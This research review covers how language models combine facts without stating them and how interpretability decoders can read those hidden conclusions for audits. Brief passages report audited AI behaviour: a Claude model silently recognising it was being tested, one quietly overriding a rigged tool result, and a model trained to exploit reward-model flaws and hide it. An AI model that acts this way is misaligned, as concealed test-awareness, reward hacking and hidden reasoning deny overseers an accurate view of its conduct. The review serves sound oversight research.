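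How well a model knows the second fact may also matter, although latent composability already requires the model to state it. A model may recall a fact more easily from one starting point than from another. Questions like "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1953?" are common, but few texts identify an actor by the number of an awards ceremony. Gemini's published examples fit this idea. A proper test would group the questions by how confidently the model states the second fact when asked for it alone, then compare countries and years within each group.

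Poor recall can't be the only reason for failure, because models can also fail when the prompt supplies every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last is a question about a birth year that can be answered only by combining two of the earlier sentences. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that. The largest showed a slight advantage, but most of it disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The bridge entity in this test is a person and the answer is a year, so small models have trouble chaining facts even when the bridge is not a year.

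Opus 4.5 did far better on a comparable task. When the prompt contained tables with all the facts and repeated the problem, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The tables list each fact under the exact value the model needs to look up, so it only has to match text. Recalling a fact from memory seems to be the harder part for a model of this size.

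Finally, pretraining text may use some facts as second hops more often than others. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a fact worked as a second hop only if it had appeared in that role during training. Ordinary text may offer many such examples for countries, as when an article gives someone's birthplace and then mentions the country's language or government. It may offer few for years, because articles seldom go from a person's birth year to the host of that year's Olympics. Even if models don't need training examples of every particular chain, they may still need examples of the second fact in that role. No one has yet checked how often the second facts in SOCRATES appear as second hops in pretraining text.

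## Reading unspoken conclusions to audit a model

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew which bridge entity to look for, but an auditor often doesn't. Suppose a bank uses a language model to score loan applications, and the model gives one applicant a low score without giving a reason. The model may have inferred from her school and address that she is an immigrant. An auditor who suspects this can train a probe to detect it, but one with no particular suspicion needs a decoder, a method that puts a hidden state into words the auditor doesn't have to specify in advance.

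Two-hop questions are a good test for decoders because the experimenter knows the unstated step. In the Dallas question, the experimenter can withhold the answer "Texas" from the decoder and check whether it produces "Texas" anyway. The loan example doesn't allow this check because nobody knows what the model concluded.

A decoder can pass this test without reading the model's conclusion, though. Many decoders are language models that already know Dallas is in Texas. If a decoder can see the question, it can name Texas even when the model went straight from Dallas to Austin. It can also infer Texas from the answer, so the experimenter should withhold both. Even then, the decoder may find "Dallas" in the hidden state and do the first hop itself. A stricter test would use a model with false beliefs, such as the ones Shi fine-tuned to treat someone as a citizen of Japan. The decoder should name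 Japan if it reads the model's conclusion, and the person's real country if it does its own reasoning.

### Decoding what a model computes over dots

Outside researchers can't see what Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro computes when filler follows the question, but they can look inside open models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the hidden states at filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The filler was a row of dots, a run of numbers or the alphabet, and the models had to answer immediately afterwards. There were four tasks:

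- **One-fact addition**, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- **Two-fact addition**, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- **Letter position**, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- **Systems of equations** with nonsense variable names, in which the prompt supplies every number.

Only the letter task consists of two-hop questions. In the example, Haryana is e1 and its capital, Chandigarh, is the bridge entity. The second hop depends on spelling rather than a fact about the world. Filler helped on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. With filler, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% on the equations and from 61% to 70% on letter position, but only from 21% to 24% on two-fact addition.

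The decoder needs no training and no labels:

1. Save the hidden state at every filler position and layer.
2. Project the states from the second half of the model onto the vocabulary. From each token's probability, subtract its average at the same position and layer across all the examples, which removes tokens that are always likely.
3. Add up what remains for each token over all positions and layers, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
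4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was reasoning about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The table shows how often this recovered the hidden step when the model had answered correctly. For two-fact addition, both atomic numbers had to be found. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge for the second column of figures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the third. In both columns, a step counted as found if it was among the judge's top two guesses.

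| Task and model | In the top two tokens, no judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

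The figures without a judge are lower. For the numerical tasks, they come from ranking only number tokens, so they apply only when the auditor already knows that the hidden step is a number.

The judge's contribution is harder to interpret. Brauer and colleagues replaced the two atomic numbers in the list with random ones and left the other tokens alone. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82% to 39% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90% to 28% for Kimi K2. They conclude that the judge selects from candidates in the list rather than generating its own. But judges given shuffled lists were right only about 1% of the time, so an accuracy of 28% to 39% without the numbers suggests that Sonnet often inferred the atomic number from a word like "tungsten" in the list. The same could happen with Haryana and Chandigarh, so the 62% to 67% found without a judge is the safer estimate for two-hop questions. The equations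 avoid this problem because a judge can't guess the value of a nonsense variable, and the judges added almost nothing there.

There is also some evidence that the models use what they compute over the filler. On one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues replaced the information that later tokens read from 100 dots with the corresponding information from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, a similar replacement produced the other answer in 6% of cases. So the filler influences the answer but seldom determines it, perhaps because the model can still read the original question.

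An auditor would have trouble applying this decoder to a single loan application. Subtracting the average requires many prompts of the same form, with filler in the same places, and ordinary prompts have no filler. Without filler, the two atomic numbers were only weakly readable where DeepSeek V3 produced its answer. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks whose hidden step has a name, in models that are not trying to hide it.

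### From a hidden state to a paragraph

A list of tokens can contain "Texas", but it can't easily express that a model suspects a trick. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a decoder that writes a short text instead. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a hidden state h in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to produce the original hidden state. Its output is ĥ, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

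FVE = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor approximate h closely. The versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from the style of those summaries.

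Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concentrate on audits and don't report how often the descriptions name a bridge entity. Their findings do include conclusions that a model never wrote down:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.
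- A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer. An attribution graph supported this.
- In 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations, the descriptions indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. In seven of these ten, it never said so. For ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two of 50, and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

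The Russian case is the most convincing because the researchers found the cause independently. Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, but the measured rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic.

The researchers also gave the verbaliser to an AI agent that was investigating a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. With the verbaliser, the agent could find the underlying cause of this behaviour without access to the training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had been through the same training. It might have written about reward models because of that training rather than the hidden state it was reading.

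A related kind of decoder answers an auditor's questions about a hidden state. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that such decoders can recover facts a model learned in fine-tuning that aren't in the prompt. This is closer to recovering an unstated bridge entity than repeating the prompt is, but it doesn't test whether the model combined two facts. The decoder can also use the question to guess the answer. If an auditor asks which US state the hidden state encodes, "Texas" is a good guess even without access to the hidden state.

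### How much of the text to believe

A fluent description can be wrong in most of its details. Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) tested a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions as a whole reconstructed well, but changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). If changing a name or number makes no difference, a good reconstruction is no evidence that the original name or number was right.

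Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would be about 7%. Probes also recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic, so the verbaliser probably made up many details that were not in the hidden state.

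The 2% doesn't measure how often a verbaliser would be right about a bridge entity, because Dingeto's claims came from descriptions of ordinary web text. A model gains little by keeping every name in an article at every position, but keeping Texas helps if the model is about to use it. The same test could be run on the Dallas question by changing "Texas" to "California" in the description and measuring the reconstruction.

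Even a claim that passes may not explain the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction checks only whether a description picks out the right hidden state. They compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how the model arrived at it, and a reconstructor could score them equally. The Dallas experiments by Lindsey and colleagues could have refuted the explanation, because the model might not have answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California.

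Natural language autoencoders allow a similar experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of a hidden state from the middle of a rhyming couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout. They turned both descriptions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. Changing "Texas" to "California" in this way would test both the verbaliser and the second hop.

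*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* raises another objection, text inversion. Anthropic trains these oracles partly to predict the text around a hidden state, so an oracle may recover the nearby words and answer from them. In a two-hop question, it would recover "the state containing Dallas" and infer "Texas" from that phrase.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a verbaliser's descriptions draw on more than the nearby text and its own knowledge. The study used copies of four open models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalisers were those of the original models, so they had never learned the secrets. When the copies were given identical prompts containing none of the three words, the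 descriptions included the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. However, a secret word is easy to detect because training makes the model represent it throughout the conversation, while a bridge entity may be present at only a few positions and layers.

Better decoders have solved some of the other problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reduced both vagueness and invented details in oracles' answers, mainly with better training questions. The paper also suggests asking the oracle several times and keeping only answers that recur. In tests on secret words, accuracy rose from 47% to 94% when only answers with 80% agreement over ten attempts were kept, but just 19% of cases met that standard. Filtering therefore leaves about 18 correct answers per 100 cases instead of 47, so it suits audits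 where false accusations would do serious harm better than audits that must not miss anything.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoders' descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same during training. Chen (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) instead found that unsupported details increased, and slowed the increase with a training signal based on the whole range of hidden states that fit a description. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) made the claims more accurate by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

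Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test that resembles a two-hop question. Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the description at the last token before the answer mentioned a plausible method. Performance on this test improved early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. A higher reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a verbaliser reveals intermediate steps better. The test is lenient, because the judge saw the problem and the answer, and one success in five attempts was enough to pass.

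Their results are less encouraging for detecting whether a model used what it represents. They asked a judge to decide from the descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. After the early stages, neither longer training nor a better autoencoder improved the judge's performance. They also cite an experiment where several such methods, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

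### Two ways an audit can go wrong

Even a decoder that reads hidden states perfectly can mislead an auditor. It may name a conclusion that the answer never used, like the country at the last token of Qwen2.5-7B's prompts in the middle layers. Or the model may take a direct pathway, so that there is no conclusion to read. Here is an invented example with 1,000 correct answers to two-hop questions:

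| | Answer depends on the bridge entity | Answer doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder names it | 480 | 200 |
| Decoder doesn't name it | 120 | 200 |

The decoder names the bridge entity in 680 of the 1,000 cases, so it would score 68% on a benchmark. In 200 of those 680 cases (29%), the model's answer doesn't depend on the bridge entity, so an auditor who reported that it did would be wrong. Suppose a new version of the decoder gets better at guessing the bridge entity from traces of the question, and names it in all 400 cases where the answer doesn't depend on it. Its benchmark score rises to 88%, but 45% of its readings are now misleading. The recovery rate alone doesn't show whether a decoder has become better at reading the model or is doing more of the reasoning itself.

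A failure to decode the bridge entity is just as ambiguous. Of the 320 answers for which the decoder finds nothing, 120 do depend on the bridge entity. The decoder may have been applied to the wrong layer or token. In the reward-model audit, a verbaliser trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced the relevant terms, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The choice of layer could matter for two-hop questions too. At the last token in Gemma-3-4B, only a few layers separate "Texas" from "Austin", so a decoder that reads one layer could easily miss "Texas". The choice of token matters as well. In three of Torrielli and colleagues' four datasets, only 1% to 30% of token positions gave a description relevant to the audit.

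In the other 200 cases the decoder correctly finds nothing, but the auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion. A loan model might have learned to give low scores to certain addresses without representing anything about immigration. Immigrants would still be worse off, and a report that immigration status played no part would be badly misleading.

### What an audit report should state

Each error needs a different check. The auditor can test whether the model used a conclusion with interventions like the ones on Texas. To find influences that don't produce a readable conclusion, the auditor can change the input, for example by changing only the address on an application, which doesn't require access to hidden states.

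An audit report should therefore state:

- which layers and words the auditor read, and how many times
- whether the decoder had access to the prompt, the answer or a leading question
- how often it found conclusions of a similar kind in cases where the auditor knew what was there
- how often it reported such a conclusion where there was none (for invented tool results, Bazzani and Mossing put this at about 1%)
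- what happened when the auditor changed the conclusion inside the model, and when they changed the input

Suppose an auditor examines 40 rejected loan applications, and the decoder's output mentions immigration for 11 of them. Changing that part of the hidden state reverses the decision in three of the 11. For the other eight, the model may not have used the conclusion, or it may have held the same information elsewhere. In the remaining 29 applications, where the decoder found no such conclusion, changing the school and address reverses nine decisions. The auditor can report that an unstated conclusion about immigration affected at least three decisions, and that the school or address affected nine more by a route the decoder did not reveal. These results don't rule out an effect of immigration on the other decisions.
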